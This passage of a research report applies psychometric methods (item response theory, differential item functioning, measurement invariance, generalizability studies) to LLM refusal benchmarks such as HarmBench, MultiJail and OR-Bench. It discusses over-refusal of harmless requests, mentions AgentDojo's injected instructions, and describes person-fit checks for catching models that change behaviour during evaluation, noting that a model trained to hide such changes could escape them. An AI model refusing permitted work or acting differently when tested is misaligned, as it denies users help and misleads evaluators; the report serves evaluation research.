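Strict models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, so the harmful-request benchmarks (HarmBench and SORRY-Bench) and the false-refusal benchmark (OR-Bench-Hard) load on the refusal strictness factor with opposite signs. Averaging the raw scores therefore cancels part of the strictness they all measure. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging let 25 chosen items recover the combined ranking much more accurately, raising the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.96.

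The three factors are not three kinds of refusal. TruthfulQA doesn't measure refusal, so its separation from HarmBench is unsurprising. The placement of AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer is harder to explain, because both consist of requests that a model should refuse, but neither belongs to the strictness factor.

The scoring method is one possible explanation. Language models scored all four strictness benchmarks, and text matching scored both benchmarks in the contextual harm factor, so the factors could partly reflect what each method counts as a refusal. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this idea. Across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

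The number of factors is also uncertain. As a check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the individual responses and tested its predictions on models left out of the fitting. A second dimension improved the predictions about twice as much as a third did, and a fourth added little. Two dimensions scored best on one standard criterion that penalises complexity. The researchers consider "at least two" the robust conclusion.

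### Willingness to refuse and discernment

Signal detection theory separates a model's strictness from its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It converts the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests into z-scores, the positions on a normal curve that correspond to those percentages. The difference between the two z-scores is discriminability, which this section calls discernment to avoid confusion with an item's discrimination. Strictness is measured by the response criterion, which is minus half the sum of the z-scores. A lower criterion means the model refuses more readily.

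For example, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones has the same discernment, 2.55, as a model that refuses 69% and 2%. They are equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the first refuses much more readily. It would score far higher on a benchmark with only harmful requests.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured response bias (the criterion) and discriminability (discernment) in 13 models. Their system prompts covered eight priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests or answering directly, at three levels of clarity. All 13 models were more willing to refuse with the refusal prompts than with the direct-answer prompts. As the prompts became clearer, the average criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while average discernment stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

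We used the published test statistics to do a rough G study for this report. Differences between models account for about 91% of the variance in each of the two measures, willingness and discernment. The prompt's priority and clarity together account for about 4% of the variance in willingness and less than 1% in discernment. Discernment therefore looks somewhat more like a trait than willingness does, at least across these prompts.

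The models' share would probably be smaller under more extreme conditions, such as harmful personas, which none of the prompts asked for. It may also be too high because three of the models answered only about 30 requests while the other ten answered 850, so some of the apparent differences between models may come from the requests. The labels are also a weakness, because a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, provided the initial ones, and a human rater agreed with the final ones on only 69% of a sample of 105 responses.

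### One benchmark, several dimensions

HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so it is a fairer test of whether refusing harm is a single tendency. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the published responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench requests. The data came from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard on which two language models score each response. A response passed only if both models gave it full marks.

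HarmBench has three types of request. Standard items (199) directly ask for something harmful, contextual items (99) add a longer background text, and copyright items (100) ask for protected text such as lyrics. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and compared predictions, repeating this with five different splits.

| Statistical model | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
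| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, one dimension per type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one dimension per subject area | 7 | 0.255 |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case against one dimension. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so a properly fitted 2PL should match the visible responses at least as well. The published figures imply that it matched them much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure did not find a good solution. The one-dimensional 3PL is a better baseline. Moving from it to three dimensions raises the typical probability given to the correct outcome from about 72% to 77%. Three dimensions also did better in all five splits and when both models used the Rasch formula (0.330 with one dimension and 0.263 with three), so one dimension is clearly not enough for the full benchmark.

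Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Models' tendencies on standard and contextual items correlated at 0.785, while their tendencies on copyright items correlated with the other two types at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised during training. A model that tries to provide a song's lyrics and gets them wrong may pass the item without refusing. Responses to copyright requests were also unusually unstable in Larsen's repeated runs.

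Without the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted better than one in all five splits, but the log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. This means the typical probability assigned to the observed response rose from about 74.6% to 75.7%. Some of this gain may not be real, because the one-dimensional baseline was again the 2PL, which had fitted badly on the full set.

One number can still rank the models well. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fits a one-dimensional 2PL to each of six safety benchmarks, including all 400 HarmBench items. On every benchmark, the rank correlation between the θ estimates and the raw scores was at least 0.97. But this agreement doesn't test whether a benchmark measures only one trait, because a single θ fitted to the weapons and lyrics test would also reproduce the total scores of A and B while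 hiding the difference between them. Spagliardi and colleagues also note that safety may not be a single trait.

### Refusal across kinds of harm and languages

The main evidence that refusal is one trait comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026). They tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages that covers 18 categories of harm, from theft to self-harm. Each configuration gave ten responses to each request in each language, about 1.9 million responses in all. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above their cut-off of 3 for treating data as one-dimensional. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism.

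A further check supports treating refusal as one dimension. If refusing theft requests were a separate tendency, responses to different theft requests would still be correlated after the statistical model had accounted for overall safety. The remaining correlation averaged 0.027 for requests in the same category and 0.004 for requests in different categories, both well below the conventional warning level of 0.2.

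However, the 61 configurations are 16 base models, most of them at four sampling settings. Settings of the same model had almost identical estimates of θ (intraclass correlation 0.997), so the study has about 16 independent models, from five developers. Including each model several times does not necessarily bias the result towards one dimension, but it makes the eigenvalue ratio look more certain than it is. Zhang and colleagues refitted their IRT model with one setting per base model and got nearly the same ranking, but they did not report a new eigenvalue ratio.

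With so few models, one unusual family can also have a large effect on the factor analysis. Unsafe compliance reached 28.1% for one Grok configuration, while no configuration from another developer exceeded 11.8%. A few models that are much less safe on almost every subject will make all the subjects correlate, which raises the first eigenvalue even if the other models differ in several ways. Repeating the analysis without Grok would show how much Grok affects the result.

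On a second multilingual benchmark, XSafety, the eigenvalue ratio was 3.31, which barely passes. XSafety may measure more than one tendency, since its content differs and includes attempts to divert a model from its task. The low ratio could also be due to chance, because the team collected only one response per request. In their simulation of data with one true dimension, the first component captured 24% of the variance with one response per request and 73% with ten.

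Factor analysis describes how models differ from each other, so even a ratio of 7.37 would not prove that refusal has a single mechanism inside a model. Arm length and leg length are strongly correlated across people, although arms and legs are separate limbs. Developers who train a model thoroughly to refuse one kind of harm probably train it on the others too, which would produce a single factor even if the model used a separate mechanism for each. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals outside the usual safety categories involve more than one direction in a model's activations.

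### Agreement between other safety tests

Studies that compare a wider range of tests also disagree. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and refusal of harmful requests. It found one general factor, with self-preservation as the main exception. The same language model judged every conversation, so any general preference it had for some models' responses would add to that factor.

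*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared two tests of harmful compliance, one in ordinary chat and the other with models that carry out tasks using software tools. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The correlation fell to 0.50 with an easier version of the chat test, on which half of the models refused everything. Two safety benchmarks can therefore correlate weakly because one of them is too easy, even if they measure the same tendency.

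*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that four benchmarks ranked 12 models in essentially unrelated orders, with an agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, which tests compliance with harmful tasks, and among the least safe on AgentDojo, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. This is good evidence that agent safety is not a single trait, but weak evidence about refusal, because a model can fail AgentDojo without anyone asking it for something harmful.

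Desai and colleagues likewise found that benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. For refusal, this may be partly because the word covers both declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and improving one tends to worsen the other.

### How far the results conflict

The HarmBench and MultiJail results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the same data can have a dominant first dimension and a useful second one. The eigenvalue ratio tests whether the first dimension is much larger than the second, while held-out prediction tests whether the second improves prediction at all.

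The HarmBench correlations show how easily this can happen. Scores on the standard and contextual items correlate at 0.785, which gives eigenvalues of 1.785 and 0.215. Their ratio is 8.3, higher than MultiJail's 7.37. With copyright included, the three published correlations give a ratio of about 3.9, still above the cut-off of 3. HarmBench might well have passed the same test as MultiJail, though these comparisons are rough because Zhang and colleagues worked from individual responses, which contain more noise.

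The benchmarks' content explains part of the remaining difference. None of MultiJail's 18 categories covers copyright, and most of its items are short questions with no background text. The HarmBench items that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used also seem to exclude copyright, judging by their number. In that study, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, as expected if both mainly measure a general tendency to refuse harmful requests.

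The most plausible reading is that models differ mainly in one broad tendency to refuse harmful requests, with smaller differences that depend on the type of request. Refusal of copyright-related requests is different enough to need its own score. False refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, also needs its own score, because without one an evaluator can't tell whether a model refuses harmful requests because it recognises them or because it refuses readily in general.

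A tendency that holds across many models may not hold for a particular pair. In the study of 25 personas, Gemma-3-27B complied unsafely more often than Qwen3.5-9B with misinformation requests but less often with requests about violence. A single θ can't produce this reversal. Unless the judge's errors in the violence category caused the reversal, the two models differ consistently within each subject area, and averaging over both areas hides most of that difference.

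### Data that would settle the question

A decisive study would need many separate base models from many developers, each tested at one sampling setting. Every model would receive direct, contextual and copyright requests, along with harmless requests on the same subjects, several times each. The same judges would label all the responses, so that differences in scoring could not create a factor. For copyright requests, the judges would also distinguish refusals from failed attempts to recall the text.

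The analysis would compare how well two statistical models predict hidden responses. One has a single θ, and the other has a general tendency plus a smaller specific one for each type of request. Desai and colleagues run a simpler version of this test, checking whether one shared θ predicts hidden responses on a pair of benchmarks as well as two separate ones do. They resample whole model families to calculate confidence intervals for the correlations between benchmarks, so that near-copies of a language model do not count as independent evidence. They have published their item-level responses, so other researchers could run part of the comparison now.

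The models would then have to answer the same requests under several personas and registers. If a persona lowered refusal of weapons requests by 20 points but left copyright refusals unchanged, the two kinds of refusal would need separate trait shares, even if they were closely correlated under plain requests.

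## Testing whether an evaluation measures the same thing in every condition

Adding a persona to a request can change how readily a model refuses, but it can also change what the request means. Suppose a test has five requests, one of which asks how to open a locked door without a key, and a model refuses each 80% of the time. When the user adds "I'm a locksmith", refusals of the lock request fall to 20% and the other four stay at 80%, so the overall refusal rate falls to 68%. Another persona might lower refusals of all five requests to 68%, which gives the same overall rate.

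With the second persona, the model has become less inclined to refuse harmful requests. With the locksmith, one request has become reasonable, and the model treats the other four as before. We can distinguish these cases by the rates for individual items, but not by the overall rate.

Psychologists have the same problem when they translate a questionnaire or give it to a new group of people. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its scores relate to the underlying tendency in the same way in every group.

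### A definition and three levels

William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, restate it in a form that amounts to

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

Here X is the set of responses to the items, θ is the underlying tendency, g is the group, and F is the probability distribution of the responses. For a refusal test, g can be the condition and θ the model's tendency to refuse in that condition. The equation means that once we know θ, also knowing the condition doesn't help us predict the model's response to any item. A persona can lower θ without violating invariance, but the locksmith persona violates it because no single value of θ predicts both the 20% and the unchanged 80%.

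Full invariance is a strict requirement, so researchers usually test for it in stages. They start from a simple equation for each item:

item score = intercept + loading × tendency + error

The loading measures how strongly the item's score depends on the tendency, and the intercept is the expected score when the tendency is zero. For yes-or-no responses, an item's discrimination in item response theory corresponds to the loading, and its difficulty helps determine the intercept. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

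| Level | What must be the same in both conditions | What an evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which tendency | Whether refusal has the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings | The size of the gaps between models |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts | The average tendency in each condition |

Suppose a villain persona makes every model answer a certain request, however strict the model is otherwise. The item's loading falls to about zero because the response no longer depends on the model's strictness. If this happens to many items, the gap in refusal rates between a strict model and a lenient one will shrink, even if their underlying tendencies to refuse differ as much as before. The locksmith persona lowers an intercept instead. It makes every model more likely to answer the lock request, so a comparison of averages would exaggerate the fall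 in the tendency to refuse.

An evaluator can report that refusals of a fixed set of requests fell from 80% to 68% whether or not invariance holds, because the claim is only about those requests. Invariance is needed to conclude that the persona made the model less safe, or to expect a similar fall with other harmful requests.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models with the same overall tendency to refuse respond to it differently across groups or conditions. The Mantel-Haenszel test checks for DIF by matching models on that tendency and comparing how often they refuse each item across those groups or conditions.

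Suppose an evaluator has 30 models from each of two developers, X and Y. The evaluator first estimates each model's overall tendency to refuse and sorts the models into two bands, lenient and strict, then counts refusals of each item within each band. The table gives invented counts for two items.

| Item | Band | Refusals by X's models | Refusals by Y's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | Lenient | 4 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
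| Item 1 | Strict | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Item 2 | Lenient | 2 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| Item 2 | Strict | 15 of 20 | 9 of 10 |

The last step combines the bands into one odds ratio for each item:

odds ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each band, A of X's models refused and B did not, C of Y's models refused and D did not, and N is the total number of models. A ratio of 1 means that matched models from the two developers have equal odds of refusing.

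X's models refuse item 1 more often than Y's, 22 times to 17, but the odds ratio is (4 × 12 + 18 × 1) / (6 × 8 + 2 × 9), which is 66/66, or 1. (N is 30 in both bands and cancels.) Item 1 therefore has no DIF, and the totals differ because X has more strict models. For item 2, the totals are equal, at 17 each, but the odds ratio is (2 × 12 + 15 × 1) / (8 × 8 + 5 × 9), or 0.36. Among equally strict models, X's have about a third of the odds of refusing item 2 that Y's have, a difference hidden by the equal totals.

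A low odds ratio can have several causes. X's models might interpret the request differently, or X might have trained them less thoroughly on that subject. Briggs writes in *Differential Item Functioning* that DIF is necessary but not sufficient for an item to be biased. The result could also be chance. With only 60 models, the usual significance test would not flag item 2, even though the odds differ by a factor of almost three.

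### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues applied this test to HarmBench, comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. If the benchmark measures only a general tendency to refuse, models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass an item whichever company made them. The average pass rates were similar, at 86.6% for OpenAI and 88.9% for Anthropic.

They sorted the models into three bands and calculated an odds ratio for each of 398 items. With so many items, some will differ by chance, so they simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no developer differences and recorded the largest difference in each set. They flagged an item only if its difference exceeded 95% of those maximums.

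At this strict cutoff, the test flagged 13 items when the team matched models on one overall score. Only one flag remained when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright requests. With the same change, a second test, based on logistic regression, went from 17 flags to two.

Matching models on a single score can produce flags like these when the score combines different tendencies. Two models can have the same total even though one is strict about weapons and the other about song lyrics. Matching on the total treats them as equally strict, so the weapons and lyrics items appear biased in opposite directions. Matching on weapons and lyrics separately removes this apparent bias. The disappearance of the flags therefore fits the evidence that HarmBench measures more than one tendency.

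Narrower matching can also hide real differences between developers. If one company's models are stricter about copyright, that strictness becomes part of the copyright score used for matching, and the comparison no longer detects it. Stewart and colleagues warn about this and don't conclude that the developers are alike. When they matched models by subject area instead, two cybercrime items were still flagged.

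The strict cutoff also makes the disappearance look more complete than it was. Stewart and colleagues published counts for a looser cutoff, which about 5% of items, or 20 of 398, should pass by chance. With the single score, 94 items passed, and 50 still passed with the narrower matching. Some of these may be false alarms, because models from one developer share training methods and the simulation did not allow for that. But the looser counts suggest that narrower matching removed roughly 60% of the flags beyond those expected by chance, rather than nearly all of them.

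In the same study, 48 closed models passed 77.6% of items on average and 33 open-weight models passed 50.7%, yet no item had a strict DIF flag between the two groups. Two groups can differ greatly in safety without DIF, as long as equally safe models are equally likely to pass each item whichever group they belong to.

### An equation for refusal in several languages

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares two groups at a time. Multi-group item response theory fits one statistical model to all the groups together and estimates how far each item departs from the general pattern. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the ten-language MultiJail benchmark. With the report's usual letters for discrimination and difficulty, their equation is

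P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(i) × [θ(j) + δ(j,L) − b(i) − γ(L) − τ(i,L)]))

for model j, request i and language L.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a(i) | Discrimination: how sharply request i separates safer models from less safe ones |
| θ(j) | Model j's general tendency to respond safely, measured in English |
| δ(j,L) | How much safer or less safe model j is in language L than in English |
| b(i) | How hard it is to respond safely to request i in English |
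| γ(L) | How much harder requests are in language L in general |
| τ(i,L) | How much harder request i is in language L, beyond what the other terms predict |

The language terms δ, γ and τ are zero in English, the reference language. The DIF term is τ. Suppose a request has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5, and a model has a θ of 2. In English the bracket equals 1.5, so the model responds safely 82% of the time. If the model's δ in Swahili is −0.3 and the language's γ is 0.2, the bracket falls to 1.0 and the probability to 73%. If this request also has a τ of 1, the bracket falls to 0 and the probability to 50%. The fall from 82% to 73% comes from the model and the language, while the fall from 73% to 50% is specific to this request.

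### Why the equation needs anchors

The responses alone can't determine all these terms. If we add 1 to γ for Swahili and subtract 1 from every Swahili τ, the equation makes the same predictions. Swahili could be hard in general, or each request could be hard in Swahili for its own reasons. To choose between these descriptions, we need anchors, which are items we assume work the same way in every language. Because τ is close to zero for the anchors, any change in their difficulty must come from the other terms.

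To choose their anchors, Zhang and colleagues first excluded requests with a safe response rate below 5% or above 95%, since these reveal little about differences between models. For the rest, they calculated Lord's chi-square, a statistic that compares a request's estimated difficulty and discrimination in two languages. They averaged it over the nine comparisons with English and kept the 40 requests with the lowest averages. The analysis pulls τ strongly towards zero for these 40 but doesn't fix it at zero.

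For the other 275 requests, they used a horseshoe prior. A prior is an assumption, made before analysing the data, about which values are plausible. Under the horseshoe prior, most values of τ are expected to be close to zero and a few to be large, so small estimates shrink almost to zero while large, well-supported ones change little. This prior also makes it harder for γ and τ to trade off against each other. The correlation between a language's γ and its average τ had an absolute value of 0.08 with the horseshoe prior and 0.19 with a normal prior.

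Even with anchors, adding 1 to γ and to every model's δ leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't show whether all requests are harder in a language or all models are less safe in it. Only the prior assumptions separate these two explanations. A persona that affected every request and every model equally would create the same ambiguity, and no test based on differences between items could resolve it.

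Choosing anchors from the data is also somewhat circular, because testing whether an item is stable requires a common scale, which itself requires stable items. Zhang and colleagues tried a traditional method that removes unstable items in rounds, but after their first filter it left no anchors. A request could be stable in one language but not in another. Their own 40 anchors are more stable than most items but clearly not invariant. By a separate test, they still showed one kind of DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

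The team also simulated data in which they knew which items had DIF. When half the items had it and the shifts were split evenly between the two directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all the shifts went in the same direction, 60% were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. The MultiJail estimates are closer to an even split, at 59% positive and 41% negative. But a persona could easily make many requests seem more acceptable and very few seem less acceptable, which would be closer to the case where all the shifts go in the same direction.

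### What the language study found

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations they tested were least safe in English, although researchers had generally expected models to be less safe in languages with little training data. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The proportion was similar, at 6 of 16, when the team used only one sampling setting per model.

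The difference is large for Grok, whose unsafe compliance rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok could have seemed safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests, so the team looked for signs of misunderstanding in its English, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese responses. Responses with these signs were rare, and removing them changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

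Another possibility is that English requests lose some of their force when translated. The team found the same pattern in 22 of 53 configurations on the XSafety benchmark, though this time it appeared in eight GPT configurations and in eight fewer Grok configurations. This is only partial evidence against a translation effect, because XSafety also uses translated requests.

The raw unsafe compliance rates show that these configurations are least safe in English. The equation also estimates the item-specific gaps, τ. These gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, where τ was larger than the language's overall shift for 44% and 34% of the non-anchor requests, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Language and category of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. Adjusting the scores for each language therefore wouldn't remove most of the gaps, because the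 gaps are specific to particular requests in particular languages.

The gaps also seem to be real features of the data. Estimates of τ from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.90. Including τ when predicting hidden responses raised the chance of ranking a random safe response above a random unsafe one from 88.8% to 94.0%.

Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps are more common for physical kinds of harm, such as theft, property crime and weapons, than for abstract ones such as discrimination. The evidence for theft is weak. Theft accounts for 18 of the 100 largest gaps, and these average 4.02, the highest of any category, but at least eight of them come from different translations of a single request about stealing a car. Without those eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination (2.17).

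That request is also a real example of an item whose meaning changed. A native speaker found that the Bengali version asked about warming up a car. Models responded safely to it only 43% of the time, and the analysis gave it a τ of 8.2. Because the Bengali request was a different one, the score isn't evidence that models are much worse at refusing this kind of request in Bengali. The low rate is still puzzling, because a judge should label answers about warming up a car as safe. Some models or the judge may have guessed the original meaning.

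Mistranslation explains little of the overall variation in τ. Automatic measures of translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variance, and native speakers' ratings for even less. This is partly because bad translations were rare. Native speakers rated 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and called 40 of them poor or unintelligible. But those 40 had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good translations, and six severe mistranslations were among the most extreme gaps, where two would be expected by chance. It is therefore worth checking the translations of the items with the largest gaps.

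Cultural differences may explain some of the other large gaps. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers. The same check on requests with small gaps would show whether 12 in 30 is unusual.

### Translated tests of ability

Translation can also change the difficulty of items that have nothing to do with refusal. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 open models on mathematics problems in 11 languages and general-knowledge questions in seven. Their anchors were the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. After they allowed for each language's overall difficulty, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the general-knowledge items were significantly easier or harder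 than in English.

Item difficulty carried over between languages much better than discrimination did, with average rank correlations between two languages of about 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The discrimination estimates were fairly consistent within each language, so noise alone probably doesn't explain their low correlation across languages. The loadings changed as well as the intercepts, so the tests failed metric invariance. A gap of a given size between two models may therefore not mean the same thing in both languages.

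These results don't establish how refusal items behave, but they make it risky to assume invariance. Translation can change a refusal item in more ways than it can change a mathematics problem, because whether a request is harmful can depend on local laws and customs, while a mathematics problem has the same correct answer in every language.

### Personas and registers remain untested

No published study appears to have tested refusal for measurement invariance or differential item functioning across personas or registers. The nearest evidence about personas comes from personality questionnaires. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had three models complete a standard questionnaire while playing 100 personas. In people, the answers form five clear factors, one for each Big Five trait. None of the models reproduced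 that structure, so the questionnaire failed at the configural level.

That study compared people with models playing personas, not one persona with another, and its models date from 2023. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) points out that questionnaires often fail invariance tests even between groups of people, and argues that these tests are irrelevant for judging how well a model simulates a personality. This argument has some force when the question is how well a model acts, but it doesn't apply to a safety evaluation that compares scores between conditions, because that comparison depends on the items working the same way in both.

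A change in the average score is not enough to show a lack of invariance. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a finding that translating questionnaire items shifted models' scores by 5% to 20%, and describes this as a violation of invariance. But the models might express a trait more strongly in one language. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether all the items for that trait shifted together. Most persona and register effects on refusal are ambiguous in the same way, because published studies usually report them as averages over many requests.

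### Obstacles to a test across conditions

The most obvious difficulty is the small number of models. Exam boards usually test for differential item functioning (DIF) with hundreds of people in each group, while most studies of refusal have fewer than 20 models. BanglaSafe, for instance, contains matched requests in formal and colloquial Bengali, but its 18 models answered each request only once, which is too little data to estimate every item's difficulty and discrimination in each register.

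Many models are also related, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones. It isn't always clear how to group them, either. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that a standard DIF analysis requires researchers to know the groups in advance. It suggests statistical models that discover groups from the responses, but these would probably need still more data.

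One way to get more respondents is to count each persona of a model as a separate respondent, as researchers often do with questionnaires. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a language model is more like an individual or a population. Treating 300 personas as 300 respondents would make the calculations possible, but the results would describe how the items work across one model's personas and might not hold for another model.

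Conditions also differ from the groups in an ordinary DIF study because every model can answer under every persona, whereas a person usually belongs to only one of the groups being compared. Dhar and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear how to match models on ability, since the language itself changes how well a model performs. A test designed for separate groups also does not account for the same models appearing in both. Comparing each model with itself would remove the stable differences between models and make item-specific changes easier to detect.

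Generalizability theory can measure such changes. In a G study of individual responses, the component σ²(ri) measures how much the effect of a register varies between requests, and therefore the total amount of differential item functioning (DIF) in item difficulty. An evaluator can estimate it with far fewer models than item response theory needs, especially with repeated runs. A large value would suggest that the register's average effect describes many requests badly.

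The G study avoids choosing anchors by treating the average shift over all the items as the effect of the condition. This can mislead when most of the changes go in one direction. Suppose a user persona makes 60 of 100 requests legitimate, so their refusal rate falls by 50 points, and leaves the other 40 unchanged. The average shift is then a fall of 30 points, and relative to it the 40 unchanged requests look as if the persona had made models 30 points stricter. The changed requests are only 20 points from the average, so an analysis that picked the items closest to the average as anchors would wrongly pick them.

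It may be better to choose anchors by content. Before running the test, the evaluator could ask several people to read each request with the persona attached and say whether a model should still decline it. Being a locksmith is a good reason to ask about locks, but not to ask for help writing a threatening letter. The letter request could therefore serve as an anchor, while the lock request would need its own score. The readers' judgements would also help explain any DIF the analysis finds, which the statistics can't do alone.

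### Checking one model with person-fit

An evaluator with only one model to test can't run a DIF analysis, but can use person-fit statistics, which compare a respondent's answers with those expected at its estimated θ. Someone who gets the easy questions on an exam wrong and the hard ones right may have a normal total score, but the pattern suggests carelessness or cheating.

A common version, l_z, takes the log-likelihood of the responses, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that item response theory gives to each one, then subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a model's θ implies refusal probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% for four requests. If the model refuses the first two and answers the others, l_z is 0.8, which is unremarkable. If it instead answers the first two and refuses the others, l_z is −5.1, even though the refusal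 rate is still 50%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person-fit can detect a model that changes its behaviour during an evaluation. They used system prompts to make models extremely cautious on every HarmBench request, only on requests in the model's weakest category, or only when a certain phrase appeared. They set the cutoff to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. Person-fit flagged 90% of runs where the model was cautious in one category and 97% where a phrase triggered the caution, but only 35% where the model was cautious on every request.

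Uniform caution is harder to catch because it resembles the normal behaviour of a stricter model. A second check compared the model's new θ with an earlier estimate and caught 84% of those runs. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs in each of the three groups. The tested models were following explicit instructions, so a model trained to hide such changes could be harder to detect.

The same two checks could help an evaluator interpret a persona effect, although Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not use them this way. The evaluator would take each item's difficulty and discrimination from many models given plain requests, then give the same requests to one model with the persona added. If θ falls and the responses still fit, the persona has probably lowered the model's general tendency to refuse. If the fit becomes much worse, the persona has changed the responses to some requests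 more than a general shift would explain, and the evaluator should read those requests to see whether their meaning has changed. A good fit would not rule out a change of meaning that affects all the requests about equally, which could happen if the persona turns the whole conversation into fiction.

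## How many conditions an evaluation needs

The number of conditions an evaluation needs depends on how much scores vary between conditions and on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator can work out this number with a D study, which uses the variance components to predict how precise another design would be.

### The D study formulas

Suppose an evaluator draws n conditions at random from the universe of conditions, tests every model under all of them, and averages each model's scores. Averaging divides the error variance by n. For a ranking claim, the error is the interaction between model and condition. For a level claim, it also includes the shift that all the models share. This gives two coefficients and a standard error:

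G = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mc)/n]

Φ = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + (σ²(c) + σ²(mc))/n]

standard error of one model's level = √[(σ²(c) + σ²(mc))/n]

The generalizability coefficient, G, applies to claims about how models rank, and the dependability coefficient, Φ, applies to claims about their absolute scores. The published scores for 25 personas and four models gave variance components of 0.0035 for models, 0.0169 for personas and 0.0047 for the residual. The table is this report's projection from those figures. Its last column is the smallest gap between two models that would be statistically significant, 1.96 × √(2σ²(mc)/n), where σ²(mc) is the residual component and n is the number of conditions.

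| Personas tested | G | Φ | Standard error of level (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 14.7 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 54 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Ranking takes far fewer personas than estimating an absolute level. Six would bring G to 0.80, a common standard, but it takes 25 to bring Φ that high. Reducing the standard error to two points takes about 54 personas, and reducing it to one takes 216.

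The standard error is more useful than Φ for deciding whether a model passes a threshold, because Φ, like G, depends on how much the tested models differ from each other. An evaluator with only one model can't calculate Φ, but can still estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of that model's scores across conditions by √n. With few conditions, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the 95% interval needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. For ten conditions the multiplier is 2.26, so ten personas would estimate a model's level only to within about 10.5 points either way.

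The personas in ordinary apps are probably milder than these 25, so fewer would be enough. An evaluation also needs fewer personas when there are few to choose from. If a company has only 30 personas and tests ten of them, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − 10/30), which lowers it from 4.6 to 3.8 points. If it tests all 30, the choice of personas adds no error.

### Why more items cannot replace more conditions

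Adding items, which evaluators often do when a score is noisy, barely helps when most of the noise comes from the condition. In the persona data, the choice of requests adds at most 0.0004 to the residual. With one persona, even unlimited requests would reduce the standard error only from 14.7 points to 14.6.

Spreading the same requests over more personas works much better. The next table shows the projected standard error for one model from 380 responses in total, with different randomly chosen requests for each persona. The projection uses the same components and the average unsafe compliance rate of 24.9%.

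| Personas | Requests per persona | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
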